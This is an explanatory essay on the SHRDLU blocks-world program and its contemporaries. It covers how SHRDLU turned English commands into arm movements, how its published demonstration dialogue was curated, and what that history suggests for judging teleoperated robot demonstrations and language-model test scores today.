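# What the brittleness of blocks-world programs teaches about judging whether machines understand commands

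## What were the blocks-world programs?

The blocks world is a table top with a few coloured blocks, some pyramids and an open box on it, usually simulated on a computer. Researchers in artificial intelligence have used it since the 1960s to study vision, planning and language. The best-known blocks-world program is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote between 1968 and 1970 as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). SHRDLU was a command interpreter, a program that turns instructions in ordinary language into actions. A person typed an order in English, and a simulated arm on a display screen moved the blocks. Many observers took it as a sign that machines could understand language, but neither SHRDLU nor its successors worked far outside such small worlds. People who have to judge what a language model or a robot understands today are in much the same position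 as SHRDLU's audience.

### Programs that answered in English

SHRDLU and the language programs before it were rule-based, meaning that programmers wrote in advance what the machine should do with each kind of input. They were not trained on large bodies of text, as modern language models are.

ELIZA, a conversation program, has rules simple enough to follow by hand. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scans a typed sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence according to a template, and reassembles the pieces into a reply. One template matches any sentence in which "you" comes somewhere before "me". Its rule puts whatever stands between those two words after the stock phrase "What makes you think I", so "It seems that you hate me" produces "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum cast ELIZA as a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a boat ride can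 answer "Tell me about boats" without anyone assuming he has never heard of boats. Outside that convention, the trick is easy to expose. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a user who types "I am therefore I think" and gets back "How long have you been therefore you think".

The earlier program STUDENT, described in Bobrow's (1964) *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, took algebra story problems in a restricted English, turned the sentences into equations and solved them. In one problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of twenty percent of the number of advertisements he runs; he runs 45, so he gets 162 customers. STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown quantity. Winograd pointed out that if the problem then asked how many people buy things from Tom, the program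 could not connect the two phrases. Bobrow was open about using "understand" in a weak sense. By his working definition, a computer understands a portion of English if it accepts sentences from that portion and answers questions from the information in them. STUDENT meets that definition, but so would many programs that nobody would call intelligent.

Around 1970 a second group of programs handled much more of English grammar. According to Winograd, they could do this because each was confined to an area with few objects and few concepts. William Woods developed LUNAR between 1967 and 1972 to answer questions about rock samples astronauts had brought back from the moon. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks and get a figure. The database covered many samples but only a few kinds of fact about each. SHRDLU belongs to the same group, but its user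 could give it orders as well as ask it questions, and could then ask about what it had done.

Winograd's doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), issued as an MIT report, contains the conversation that made SHRDLU famous. The user first told the program to pick up a big red block. A green block was in the way, so the arm moved it to an empty space and lifted the red one, and the program printed "OK". The user then typed "grasp the pyramid". The scene had three pyramids, and the program replied, "I don't understand which pyramid you mean". The third order was to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put "it" into the box. "It" could refer to either the taller block or the one being held. The program printed which one it had chosen, put down the red block and moved a taller blue one.

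People tend to remember a later exchange, after the arm has built a stack of three blocks. The user asks when the arm picked up a certain small pyramid, and then why. The program answers that it was to get rid of it. The user keeps asking why, and the program gives the purpose behind each step: to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build the stack. When the user asks why once more, the program replies, "Because you asked me to".

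The program did all this with a vocabulary of about 200 words, and Winograd reported that it took between 5 and 20 seconds to analyse and answer each sentence. It is extraordinary work compared with ELIZA's templates. Its replies fit the scene and the history of the conversation, and when an order was unclear, it often asked for clarification or stated its assumption.

### Why the laboratory chose a toy world

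Winograd and his seniors at MIT gave several reasons for studying language in a world of toy blocks. Winograd's own reasons began with the failure of machine translation, which the American government had funded heavily until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1966 that it had not worked. Translation programs had dictionaries and grammars but no knowledge of the subject. Winograd gave the example of a sentence about city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. "They" refers to the councilmen if the sentence ends "because they feared violence", but to the women if it ends "because they advocated revolution". A program translating the sentence into French must choose between a masculine and a feminine "they", and it needs facts about councilmen and revolutionaries to do so, because no rule of grammar determines the choice.

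If language depends that much on knowledge, a program that reads newspapers would need most of what a newspaper reader knows, and nobody in 1970 could supply that. Winograd described his answer as "picking a tiny bit of the world to talk about". Such a domain is called a *micro-world*, and it is so simplified that the builders can give a program all the knowledge it needs. Within it he could study problems that are not specific to blocks, such as how to work out what "it" and "the one" refer to, or how a speaker refers back to an earlier event.

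Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the work at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, defended micro-worlds on broader grounds in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), a request for funding from the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They described an engineer who begins studying a mechanical system by pretending that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give an absurd result, infinite resistance at one particular frequency. The engineer keeps the result because experience suggests that the real system has a resonance somewhere near that frequency. The next model includes damping, and the engineer trusts it only near that frequency because it is poor elsewhere. In this model, the infinity becomes a pair of ordinary resonances close together.

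They wrote that each of the engineer's models describes "a fairyland" so simplified that nearly every statement about it would be "literally false if asserted about the real world". They still thought such models indispensable, in everyday thinking as much as in engineering, and proposed to build a collection of them and learn how to draw ideas from them without being misled by their falsehood.

The defence is good, but it depends on the engineer knowing roughly where each model goes wrong and replacing it with a better one when it has done its job. It justifies using micro-worlds as a stage in research, but not treating success in a micro-world as success in the real world. Minsky and Papert did not claim otherwise. In the same proposal, they wrote that AI techniques did very well on "toy" problems by human standards, but that existing programs hardly approached the competence of a small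 child once a task called for some understanding of space, time or people's desires.

Minsky and Papert believed that adding knowledge could close the gap. They listed what a program would need to know to follow one children's story, in which a girl criticizes a boy's ball so that he will trade it for her lollipop. Their long list included bargaining, ownership, pretending and anger. "But it is not endless. It is only large", they concluded. They guessed that the equivalent of less than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence in the real world, though assembling them would take many years of work.

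People often asked why Minsky and Papert's laboratory worked on special problems such as machine vision when its subject was supposed to be intelligence in general. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) replied that a young science does best to understand a few particular problems very thoroughly. Their two main "experimental subject worlds" were the blocks world and children's stories, which they thought more instructive than the puzzles, games and theorems that earlier researchers had concentrated on. They also conceded that each of their toy programs could do only one kind of thing and usually needed major redesign to do anything else.

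### What a correct response can show

That last weakness is called *brittleness*. A brittle program works well on the cases its builders expected but fails abruptly when the wording, the setting or the subject changes a little. Winograd used the term in 1974 to describe computer systems that "can't bend at all without breaking". A blocks-world program is brittle if it obeys "pick up the red block" but fails completely when the user mistypes one word.

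Whether anyone notices a program's brittleness depends on who picks the cases. Winograd picked them for the dialogue in his thesis, which makes it a *demonstration* rather than a *test*, where someone other than the builder picks them. Minsky and Papert printed a version of that dialogue in their proposal and warned that it "cleverly exhibits its virtues in a particular situation". Winograd also wrote that a person who knew nothing of the program or its grammar should be able to type any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and expect the program to understand it. That standard would make a good test, which one could run by seating strangers at the terminal and counting the sentences SHRDLU handled correctly.

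*Scaffolding* is anything people supply from outside a system that the system needs in order to succeed. SHRDLU, for example, had no camera. Winograd assumed the robot had some sort of eye, and he entered the shape, size, colour and position of every object as data before the conversation started, so the program never had to find the red block in an image.

*Attribution* is an observer's inference from what a machine did to what it can do or understands. Someone who sees the arm lift the right block and says the program knows what "pick up" means has made an attribution. It may be correct, but Winograd concluded from ELIZA that people often "read into a program's behavior" their own ideas of what it understands. Weizenbaum had made a similar point about ELIZA's users, who credited the program with background knowledge and insight they were supplying themselves.

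Suppose a user types "pick up the red block" and the arm picks it up. An observer could make three claims about the machine, each stronger than the last. The first is that it did the right thing once, which anyone who can see the screen can check. The second is that it would do the right thing across wordings and scenes, for example if the user said "lift" or "grab", if the block stood behind the box, or if there were two red blocks. One success is very weak evidence for this, and testing many cases that the builders did not choose would give better evidence. The third claim is that the machine understands the command. More cases help only up to a point here, since two people could agree on every result and still disagree about what understanding requires.

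Two neighbouring questions in SHRDLU's dialogue show that a correct answer may not reflect understanding. Asked whether a block can support a pyramid, the program correctly printed "Yes". Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it printed "I don't know". Winograd's notes on the dialogue explain that the program had searched the scene and found a pyramid sitting on a block, but no pyramid sitting on another pyramid. If no pyramid had been resting on a block, the first answer would presumably have been "I don't know" as well. The "Yes" depended on how the blocks happened to be arranged and not on the shape of a pyramid, though a reader who sees only that answer will probably suppose that the program has some grasp of flat and pointed tops.

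Language models and robots now carry out instructions far beyond what a program of 1970 could handle, but people still judge them from demonstrations and test scores. Those judgements may repeat three errors that observers may have made about SHRDLU. The first is to treat chosen cases as typical, and so to infer from one success that a machine is reliable, without further trials. The second is to credit a machine with more than it has shown, for example by taking a correct reply as proof of understanding. The third is to count what people supplied as the machine's own achievement, such as the list of objects that Winograd typed in before the conversation began.

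## How did SHRDLU turn an English command into an action?

When a user typed an order, SHRDLU already held a list of objects that Winograd had entered. It used three parts to turn the order into a movement of the arm: a grammar of English, routines that worked out what words and phrases meant, and a collection of facts and procedures about blocks. Winograd reported that on the laboratory's PDP-10 computer, the grammar and the general rules of meaning took about 22,500 units of memory, the dictionary and the procedures for handling blocks took 16,500, and the current scene took only 2,500.

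SHRDLU's English routines exist to produce goals for its block-handling procedures, so the program is easier to follow if one starts with the goals rather than the English.

### Facts and goals

SHRDLU stored the scene as short statements in brackets. For example, (IS B1 BLOCK) means that object B1 is a block, (COLOR-OF B1 RED) means that B1 is red, and (SUPPORT B1 B2) means that B2 rests on B1. Each object also had a size and a position, which the program stored as three coordinates.

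Winograd had the program store which objects supported which, because it needed that information every time it planned a move. Whenever an object changed place, a small procedure deleted the old support fact and wrote a new one. Other relations came up too rarely to be worth storing. If someone asked whether one block was behind another, the program calculated the answer from their coordinates.

The procedures that used these facts were written in Micro-Planner, a programming language that Winograd built with Gerald Sussman and Eugene Charniak. It was a cut-down version of PLANNER, which Carl Hewitt had designed at MIT. In Micro-Planner, the programmer states a goal instead of naming the next routine to run, as most programming languages require. The system searches the stored facts for one that satisfies the goal. If it finds none, it looks for a procedure that can achieve goals of that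 form and runs it.

Winograd introduced Micro-Planner with a small logical puzzle. The system stores the facts that Turing is human, Socrates is human and Socrates is Greek, along with a procedure for proving that something is fallible by proving that it is human. A user then asks for something that is both fallible and Greek. The system may try Turing first and prove that he is fallible, but it can't prove that he is Greek, so the second goal fails. A program that simply started over would keep finding Turing forever. Micro-Planner records each choice, so it goes back to the latest one, replaces Turing with Socrates, and succeeds. Programmers call this *backtracking*.

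SHRDLU found objects on the table in the same way. In his 1974 lectures, Winograd showed how the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" becomes five goals, which the program tries in order:

1. (IS ?X1 BLOCK): find a block and call it X1.
2. (COLOR-OF ?X1 RED): check that X1 is red.
3. (EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1): check that X1 has the same height, width and depth.
4. (IS ?X2 PYRAMID): find a pyramid and call it X2.
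5. (SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2): check that X1 supports X2.

Suppose the scene has three blocks and two pyramids: a green cube B1, a tall red block B2, a red cube B3, a pyramid B4 on the table and a pyramid B5 on top of B3. If the program tries the objects in that order, it starts with B1, which passes the first goal but fails the second because it is green. The program goes back to its last choice and tries B2, which is a red block but is too tall to be a cube. B3 passes the first three goals. For the fourth, the program picks pyramid B4, but the fifth goal fails because B4 is on the table. The latest choice was the pyramid, so the program keeps B3 and replaces B4 with B5. The fifth goal succeeds, so B3 is the object the phrase describes.

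The five goals only describe an object, so the program could use them in a command to pick the cube up or in a question about it. If X1 already stands for B3 when the program begins, the same goals test whether B3 fits the description. Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* gives variants for other phrases. For a cube that supports three pyramids, the program must find three objects that satisfy the last two goals. For a cube that supports no pyramids, it must find none. For a cube that supports every pyramid, it looks for a pyramid the cube does not support and succeeds if it finds none.

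### From words to goals

Winograd wrote SHRDLU's grammar as a set of programs in PROGRAMMAR, a language he designed for the purpose. Linguists usually wrote a grammar as a list of rules, such as "a noun phrase is a determiner followed by a noun". In Winograd's grammar, that rule becomes an instruction to look for a determiner and, if there is one, to look for a noun. He needed only a handful of these programs, one for each main unit of English, such as the clause, the noun group and the verb group, and each could call the others.

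The programs also labelled every unit they found with features such as "command", "question", "plural" or "passive". Winograd took this idea from the systemic grammar of the linguist M. A. K. Halliday, who treated a sentence as the result of a series of choices that each convey some meaning. Later routines could use these labels instead of examining exactly how the words were arranged.

Winograd's thesis follows the order "pick up a big red block" through the grammar:

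- The clause program looks at the first word. It is a verb, which suggests a command, so the clause program calls the verb-group program, which accepts "pick" as the main verb.
- The dictionary marks "pick" as a verb that can take a particle. The next word, "up", is a particle, and the dictionary has an entry for the pair. The entry says that "pick up" needs one object.
- The clause program calls the noun-group program to find that object. It finds "a", which is singular and indefinite, so it does not bother to look for a number, since nobody says "a three blocks".
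- It then collects adjectives until it runs out of them, which gives "big" and "red".
- It finds the noun "block" and checks that it is singular, to agree with "a".
- The sentence has ended, and the verb has its one object, so the parse is complete.

Writing grammar as programs helped most with words that disrupt the normal order of parsing, such as "and". When the parser reaches "and", it stops to run a special program that looks for another unit of the same kind as the one just completed. In "the giraffe ate the apples and peaches", the last unit is the noun "apples", so the program finds the noun "peaches" and joins the two. In "the giraffe ate the apples and drank the vodka", no noun follows "and", so the program fails. It tries again when the larger unit "the apples" is complete and fails again, then succeeds with the whole phrase "ate the apples", which it joins to "drank the vodka".

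The five goals above came from the dictionary. Its entry for "cube" defines a cube as a block with equal dimensions, which supplies the first and third goals. "Red" supplies the second, "pyramid" the fourth and "supports" the fifth.

Some dictionary entries gave more than one meaning and a way to choose between them. "Contain" has one meaning when a container, such as the box, does the containing, and another when a construction, such as a stack, does. A stack contains a cube if the cube is one of its parts. The program chose between meanings using rough category labels on each word. These labels also let it dismiss some questions without looking at the scene. When asked whether the table could pick up blocks, it answered "No" because picking up requires something animate and the dictionary labelled the table inanimate.

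Each of these entries is a call to a small program, though it looks like a list. Simple words need only a standard program, but Winograd could write a more elaborate one when a word needed one. "Pick up" means grasp and lift if the object is a single block, but if the user says "pick up all of your toys", it means put them away, and SHRDLU packs them into the box. The program for "one" searches the earlier conversation, so after "a big red block", it interprets "a little one" as a little red block.

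The word "the" also has its own program, which looks for a single object that the speaker could have in mind. SHRDLU rejected "grasp the pyramid" because there were three pyramids in the scene. A little later, the user asked what the box contained, and SHRDLU's answer mentioned a blue pyramid. When the user then asked what "the pyramid" was supported by, SHRDLU could answer because the conversation had just singled out one pyramid.

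### How the scene guides the reading

Winograd designed these stages to run together, so SHRDLU could start interpreting a sentence before it had finished parsing it. As soon as the grammar had found a phrase, a meaning routine could check whether the phrase made sense, and that routine could consult the facts about the table.

The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, and grammar alone cannot choose between them. In one, the blue pyramid is already on a block, and the user wants it in the box. In the other, the block is in the box, and the user wants the pyramid on top of it.

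The noun-group program first takes "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase. The word "the" triggers a search for such an object. No blue pyramid is on a block at that point in the dialogue, so the search fails, and the parser shortens the phrase to "the blue pyramid". It then reads "on the block in the box" as the place where the pyramid should go, and the arm puts it there. If a blue pyramid had been on a block, the search would have succeeded, and the program would presumably have responded to the same command by putting that pyramid into the box.

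The parser recovers from a mistake differently from Micro-Planner, which automatically backtracks to its last choice. Winograd left automatic backtracking out of PROGRAMMAR because he thought blind retrying was "tremendously" inefficient in a grammar. When a phrase fails to parse, a PROGRAMMAR program can check why and choose what to try next. The parser therefore follows one reading at a time and gives it up only when something goes wrong.

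SHRDLU handled ambiguous words by keeping all their possible meanings and discarding the ones that did not fit. "Green" can mean coloured green, unripe or inexperienced, and "ball" can mean a toy or a dance. That makes six combinations for "the green ball", but the category labels leave only the green-coloured toy, since only fruit is unripe, only people are inexperienced and a dance has no colour. When two meanings survived and neither was clearly better, the program asked the user to choose. For example, a user who asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes had to say whether that meant directly on the surface or anywhere above it.

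### From goals to movements

Once the program has identified the block the user wants, it still has to get the arm to it. Suppose the arm is already holding a block, B2, when the user asks for another, B1. The order becomes the goal (GRASP B1), and Micro-Planner runs the procedure for grasping. This procedure checks that B1 is something the arm can lift and that the arm does not already have it. It then checks whether the hand is holding anything else. The hand is holding B2, so the procedure sets up a new goal to get rid of B2, which leads to another goal, and so on. When the program reaches an actual movement, five goals are open, and each one serves the goal above it:

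1. (GRASP B1): take hold of B1.
2. (GET-RID-OF B2): empty the hand.
3. (PUTON B2 TABLE1): put B2 on the table, which is the first place to try.
4. (PUT B2 (453 201 0)): set B2 down at an empty spot on the table, which the program has found by checking the sizes and positions of all the objects.
5. (MOVEHAND (553 301 100)): move the hand to where it must be for B2 to land on that spot.

The two sets of coordinates differ because they refer to different points. The program records an object's position by its lower front left corner, but the hand holds the object by the centre of its top. Here the hand's position is 100 units further along each axis, so B2 must be 200 units wide, 200 deep and 100 high.

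After that movement, the program lets go of B2, which completes every subgoal of the first goal. The grasping procedure then resumes with an empty hand. Before it can take B1, it must check that nothing is on top, so it sets up the goal (CLEARTOP B1). If the stored facts show that the top is clear, the goal succeeds at once. If a pyramid is there, the program must grasp the pyramid to remove it, so the grasping procedure runs inside itself. Programmers call this *recursion*, and it let Winograd avoid writing a separate procedure for each possible pile of objects. The first command of the dialogue used recursion when the arm had to clear away a green block to reach the red one.

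The MOVEHAND goal only adds a step to a plan, and the arm on the screen doesn't move until the plan is complete. If the spot chosen for B2 is in the way of a later step, that step fails, and Micro-Planner deletes the part of the plan that put B2 there and tries another place. The final plan contains just three kinds of instruction: move the hand, grip and let go.

### Questions about what it had done

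After the blocks had moved, the program kept a record of the larger goals, such as putting one object on another, and discarded smaller ones, such as moving the hand. For each recorded goal, it stored a starting time, a finishing time and a reason. The times came from a clock that advanced by one with every movement. The reason for a goal was the nearest recorded goal above it in the stack.

This record allowed SHRDLU to answer "why did you do that?". In the example with B1 and B2, a user could ask why the program had put B2 on the table. The program would look one goal up and reply that it had done so to get rid of B2. Asked why it had got rid of B2, the program would go up another step and reply that it had done so to grasp B1, though it would describe B1 by its size, colour and shape instead of printing the name. The top goal had no goal above it, so Winograd stored a special symbol there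 that produced "Because you asked me to", the reply that ends the well-known exchange in the thesis. To answer a "how" question, the program went down the stack instead and listed the steps it had taken to reach the goal.

These explanations were true in a straightforward sense, because each goal the program named had led it to make the move. The program also checked questions for false assumptions. When a user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it found no such event in its record and replied, "I can't explain a non-existent event".

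To interpret pronouns such as "it", SHRDLU needed a record of the conversation as well as of the actions. It tracked when each object was mentioned and weighed the candidates by rules of thumb. Winograd noted that a pronoun is more likely to refer to the topic of the previous sentence, or to one of that sentence's main parts, than to something deep inside a phrase. SHRDLU's choice of the taller block to put into the box fits this rule, since the order mentioned the held block only to describe the taller one.

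Another rule for interpreting pronouns uses what the speaker must already know. In Winograd's example, if someone asks, "Is there a block on a green table? What color is it?", then "it" is the block. If the first question is about a green block on a table, "it" must be the table, because nobody asks for a colour he has just named. The program applied a rule of this kind after the user asked, "does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" It answered that the thing supported the green pyramid. The user then asked, "what color is it?" The green pyramid was the last object mentioned, but its colour was already known, so the program looked further back. It said that it took "it" to mean the shortest thing, and answered "Red".

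### Learning what a steeple is

Near the end of the dialogue, the user began a question about a steeple, and the program interrupted because the word was not in its vocabulary. The user told it that a "steeple" is "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid", and the program replied that it understood. When the user asked whether there were any steeples now, it said no. The user then typed "build one", and the program built a steeple.

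The program stored the user's definition of "steeple" in the same form as Winograd's own definitions. It took "contains" in the sense that applies to stacks, so the cubes and the pyramid had to be parts of the steeple. To answer whether there were any steeples, the program used the description as a test and found nothing on the table that passed. When told to "build one", it searched the conversation as usual, interpreted "one" as "a steeple", and used the same description as a goal. It moved a red cube and two pyramids to clear one of the large green cubes, then stacked the two green cubes and a tall red pyramid. The user had not said how to arrange the three objects, but Winograd had already written a stacking procedure that sorts objects by size.

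The program could take in some facts about the user in much the same way. In one version of the dialogue, the user said he owned all the non-red blocks, but nothing that supported a pyramid. SHRDLU turned this into two new procedures for deciding what he owned. When he asked whether he owned the box, it said no, because the box contained a pyramid and the program counted a box as supporting whatever was inside it.

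In SHRDLU, "a big red block", "the one I told you to pick up" and "it" can all refer to the block B1, because the program turns each phrase into a search of the scene or of past events. No keyword program of the time could have done this. ELIZA could have turned the sentence about the steeple into a reply, but it had no simulated table on which to find or build one. STUDENT could not recognize that two different descriptions referred to the same quantity.

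Winograd also wrote that the language programs did not depend on any special subject and that people had already adapted them to other uses. Much of the design supports this claim. The clause program, the treatment of "and", the search for what "one" refers to, and backtracking have nothing to do with blocks. To apply SHRDLU to another subject, someone would have to write new dictionary entries, facts, and procedures for acting on those facts.

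## How were the demonstrations made, and how are they made now?

Most people who formed an opinion of SHRDLU never typed a sentence to it. They read its famous conversation in print or, like the audience for Winograd's 1974 lectures in Tokyo, watched a film. At least three printed versions exist, and the small differences between them partly show how Winograd put the conversation together.

### Three versions of one conversation

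The earliest version is dated 4 July 1970 and appears in the funding proposal by Minsky and Papert. The second is in Winograd's thesis, which he submitted that August and revised by January 1971. The third, which has 44 numbered turns, came out in 1972, and Winograd reprinted it with his lectures.

| Part of the conversation | July 1970 | Thesis, 1971 | Published 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to "grasp the pyramid" | Doesn't understand what the user means by "the pyramid" | Doesn't understand which pyramid he means | As in the thesis |
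| "Can a pyramid support a pyramid?" | Absent | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Number of large blocks behind a pyramid | Two | Three | Three |
| Order to put the littlest pyramid on the red cube | Absent | Present | Present |
| What the user says about the objects | "Nice", "like" | "Nice", "like" | "Mine", "own" |
| Question about what "the tallest pyramid's support supports" | Present | Present | Absent |
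| Definition of a steeple | Two cubes and a pyramid | Two green cubes and a pyramid | Two green cubes and a pyramid |

The change in the number of blocks listed behind a pyramid looks like a corrected mistake. In July, the program listed a large red block and the blue one. The later versions also list a large green cube. The arm has carried out the same orders by this point in all three versions, so if the scene started out the same, the program wrongly left out the green cube in July. Perkins (1974), in *Memory Model for a Robot*, put the same question to a different program in a copy of Winograd's scene, and it found all three blocks.

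The steeple is a similar case. In the July text, when the user defines "steeple", a red cube is standing on a large green one, with a green pyramid on top of the red cube. In ordinary English, that is already a stack containing two cubes and a pyramid, yet the program answers that there are no steeples. Its definition of a stack may have been narrower. In the later versions, a steeple needs two green cubes, so "no" is clearly right.

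The July text also leaves out at least one order. The user asks what the arm had touched "before you put the green one on the little cube", but nothing he has typed would make the arm put it there. The thesis includes the missing order, so the July text can't be the complete record of a single session.

Changing "like" to "own" made no difference to the program's answers. In the first two versions, the user calls the blue pyramid nice and then says which objects he likes. In the 1972 version, he says that the pyramid is his and then which objects he owns. Minsky and Papert remarked beside the July line that the program knew very little about liking, except that people usually like nice things. "Own" was a safer word, since a person owns whatever is his but may not like everything that is nice. Someone who read only the July version might have thought that the program had some idea of what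 it means to have preferences.

By the time of his thesis, Winograd had added to the demonstration a question the program could not answer, whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, and he explained why it couldn't.

### How Winograd prepared it

Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, said he had "very carefully worked through" SHRDLU's demonstration dialogue, "line by line". There was "some probability" that the program could answer a question outside the dialogue, and it would probably manage if the question was close in form and content to one in it. Nobody had tried to get SHRDLU to the point where another person could use it to move blocks around, and nobody was pressing them to. "Pressure was for something you could demo", he said. He thought this pressure had hurt AI by producing "Potemkin villages", programs that looked good in the demonstration but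 had too little behind them to work more generally. By this account, nobody found out how close SHRDLU came to the standard he had set in his thesis, that it should understand any reasonable sentence a stranger typed within its vocabulary.

Winograd had a good reason to choose the lines carefully. Perkins, who worked at Stanford, tested his own program, MAX, on Winograd's questions and noted that Winograd had chosen them so that every second or third one raised a new problem. Forty-four requests from a stranger would probably have repeated a few simple constructions and taught a specialist less about what the program could do. But one example of each thing a program can do doesn't show how often it can do it.

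The printed dialogue in Perkins's report adds 22 new questions to Winograd's. Perkins gave MAX formal expressions such as "YOU DO PICKUP BLOCK(COLOR = RED|SIZE = BIG)" and inserted the English sentences later. The question "do I like the box?" took two of these expressions, because MAX's "no" to the first meant only that it had no record of his liking the box. Perkins explained all this and printed the formal text under each English sentence, but a reader who skimmed the English would still think that MAX could parse it.

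Minsky and Papert were just as open about SHRDLU. Above the July dialogue, they warned that the program would do worse if the operator "changed the subject", and that its vocabulary was still very small, with most of it used in the sample. Below the dialogue, they repeated the warning, giving as an example that the program could not discuss how the faces and edges of its own blocks were related. A careful reader could infer that the dialogue, despite using most of the program's words, tried only a tiny share of the sentences they could form.

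The college web page *SHRDLU the Robot* reprints the dialogue without the warning. It takes the text from a 1993 philosophy textbook and introduces it as "a representative dialog".

### The script and the program

TWDEMO, a program from MIT that still runs on an emulator of the old hardware, reads a script and draws the user's sentences, the replies and the movements of the arm line by line. It does not run SHRDLU, though anyone watching would assume it did. Eric Swenson, a programmer who got SHRDLU itself running again in 2024, explained this in *SHRDLU Source Code?*, a forum discussion that Jones began that year. Swenson guessed that TWDEMO's makers wanted a demonstration in which nobody had to type long sentences without a mistake and the audience did not have to wait for the typing or for SHRDLU, which was much slower.

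Swenson then typed the sentences from the script into the restored SHRDLU. Most of the replies matched exactly, but to some sentences the program replied that it did not understand. At least one sentence called a function that nobody had written or that someone had removed, and the program could no longer process "to the right of" or "to the left of". Swenson suggested that the script might come from an earlier version of the program, that the surviving files might be damaged, or that the newer version of the Lisp programming language might treat the old code differently. He also raised the possibility, which he hoped was false, that the conversation had never taken place and only showed what its makers intended.

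He asked Winograd, who replied that every command and response in the script had been run through SHRDLU. Winograd said the script might combine several sessions and that he might have fixed bugs between them to get all the responses. He also said the script predated a complete rewrite of the program in 1971 or 1972, and Swenson's files came from after it. The thesis says the dialogue was "carried out in real time", which fits Winograd's account if the phrase refers to the program's speed rather than to a single session.

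On this account, the replies are real, but perhaps no single version of SHRDLU could have produced them all in a row. That matters less for a research program than for a product. If Winograd made a sentence work by fixing a fault in the grammar, the repair probably helped with similar sentences too. But readers can't tell from the printed dialogue whether he did, and if the fix helped only that one sentence, the reply shows almost nothing about the program.

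*SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page, gathers very different recollections from people who used SHRDLU at MIT. Henry Baker saw it crash "a lot". Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student, said that the original "ran like a top and never broke", and that the rewrite he worked on was "utterly robust". By 1974, Vaughan Pratt could not get a sensible response out of it. When he told Gerald Sussman, Sussman said it was a pity, because the program had worked when Winograd demonstrated it to them. Pratt also reported that Michael Fischer, one of the three readers of the thesis, never had a chance to try the program himself.

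McDonald's recollections explain some of this disagreement. In the rush before his thesis defence, Winograd patched the compiled program directly and never copied the changes back into the source code. McDonald and his colleagues kept that compiled copy and used it whenever they could, but it gradually stopped working as the laboratory kept changing its operating system. Baker, McDonald and Pratt may therefore have seen different programs, or the same program at different stages of breaking down. The missing patches are another reason why someone who rebuilds SHRDLU from the source code might not get the published replies.

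Hesse (2025), in *SHRDLU*, put numbers on the gap. Christopher Hesse took the inputs from Winograd's website and gave one point for each correct response, up to a maximum of 41. A replay of the TWDEMO script scored 40. A version of SHRDLU that students had translated into a newer form of Lisp scored 13. (Hesse also ran some recent language models, the best of which scored 38.)

The score of 13 is not a fair measure of the 1970 program. The students started from the surviving source code, which reproduces only part of the demonstration, and their translation may have added faults. Hesse ran each system once and described the scoring as "a bit ad-hoc". Many of the inputs also depend on earlier ones, so one failure can lower the score by several points. For example, a program that fails to build the stack of three blocks can't then answer a question about why it picked up a pyramid while building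 it.

The 40 is more useful. TWDEMO has no grammar and no knowledge of blocks, and would show the same replies whatever the user typed. It beat every other system because its script contained the questions. When everyone knows the questions in advance, a high score doesn't show whether a program understands them or is replaying a recording.

### Letting geologists ask the questions

The builders of LUNAR, the question-answering system for moon rocks, let other people choose the questions. In January 1971, they took it to the Second Annual Lunar Science Conference in Houston and invited the geologists there to type whatever they wanted to know about the samples. William Woods, Ronald Kaplan and Bonnie Nash-Webber wrote in their 1972 final report that the system processed 111 requests and answered 78 percent satisfactorily. Another 12 percent failed because of small clerical errors, such as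 a wrong dictionary entry, which the team could correct on the spot or soon afterwards. The remaining 10 percent failed because the system could not parse or interpret the sentence.

The team suggested that with the small errors corrected, LUNAR would have handled 90 percent. That is a reasonable estimate of the grammar's quality, but 78 percent better reflects what a geologist at the terminal could expect. A wrong dictionary entry left the user without an answer, however easy the entry was to fix, and new users would presumably have found other wrong entries.

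LUNAR's users were experts who knew what sort of facts a table of rock samples contains and had no reason to ask about anything else. SHRDLU attempted much more, and its dialogue is far more impressive to read. But we know roughly how often LUNAR worked for people who had not built it, and we have no such figure for SHRDLU.

### Edited videos and remote operators

A robot demonstration today is usually a video or a stage show, and unlike SHRDLU's demonstrations, it can conceal a person controlling the machine. The company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* visited the company to try it, NEO fetched her a bottle of water from the fridge and slowly put a few dishes in the dishwasher. An employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. The company was open about this, and said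 that operators would help with difficult chores in customers' homes while the robot learned to do them alone.

Remote operation is a sensible way to collect training examples and a fair test of a robot's hands, motors and balance, but it does not show whether the robot can follow an instruction. If a visitor asks for water and an operator hears her, it is the operator who understands the request and finds the bottle.

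Tesla has faced the same question about its humanoid robot, Optimus. At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, several of the robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Journalists soon reported that people had been controlling them remotely, at least in part, and when a guest asked, a robot behind the bar said that a human was assisting it. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus handing out bottles of water raised both hands to its head, as if to pull something off, and fell over backwards. Many viewers of the video concluded that an operator had taken off a headset while still connected. The video does not prove this, but it is hard to think of another reason for the gesture.

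Some companies now state how they made their videos. In early 2024, for example, 1X released one and said that everything in it was autonomous and ran at normal speed. That still leaves open how many attempts the robot needed, whether it had practised in that room, and what happened when someone moved the objects.

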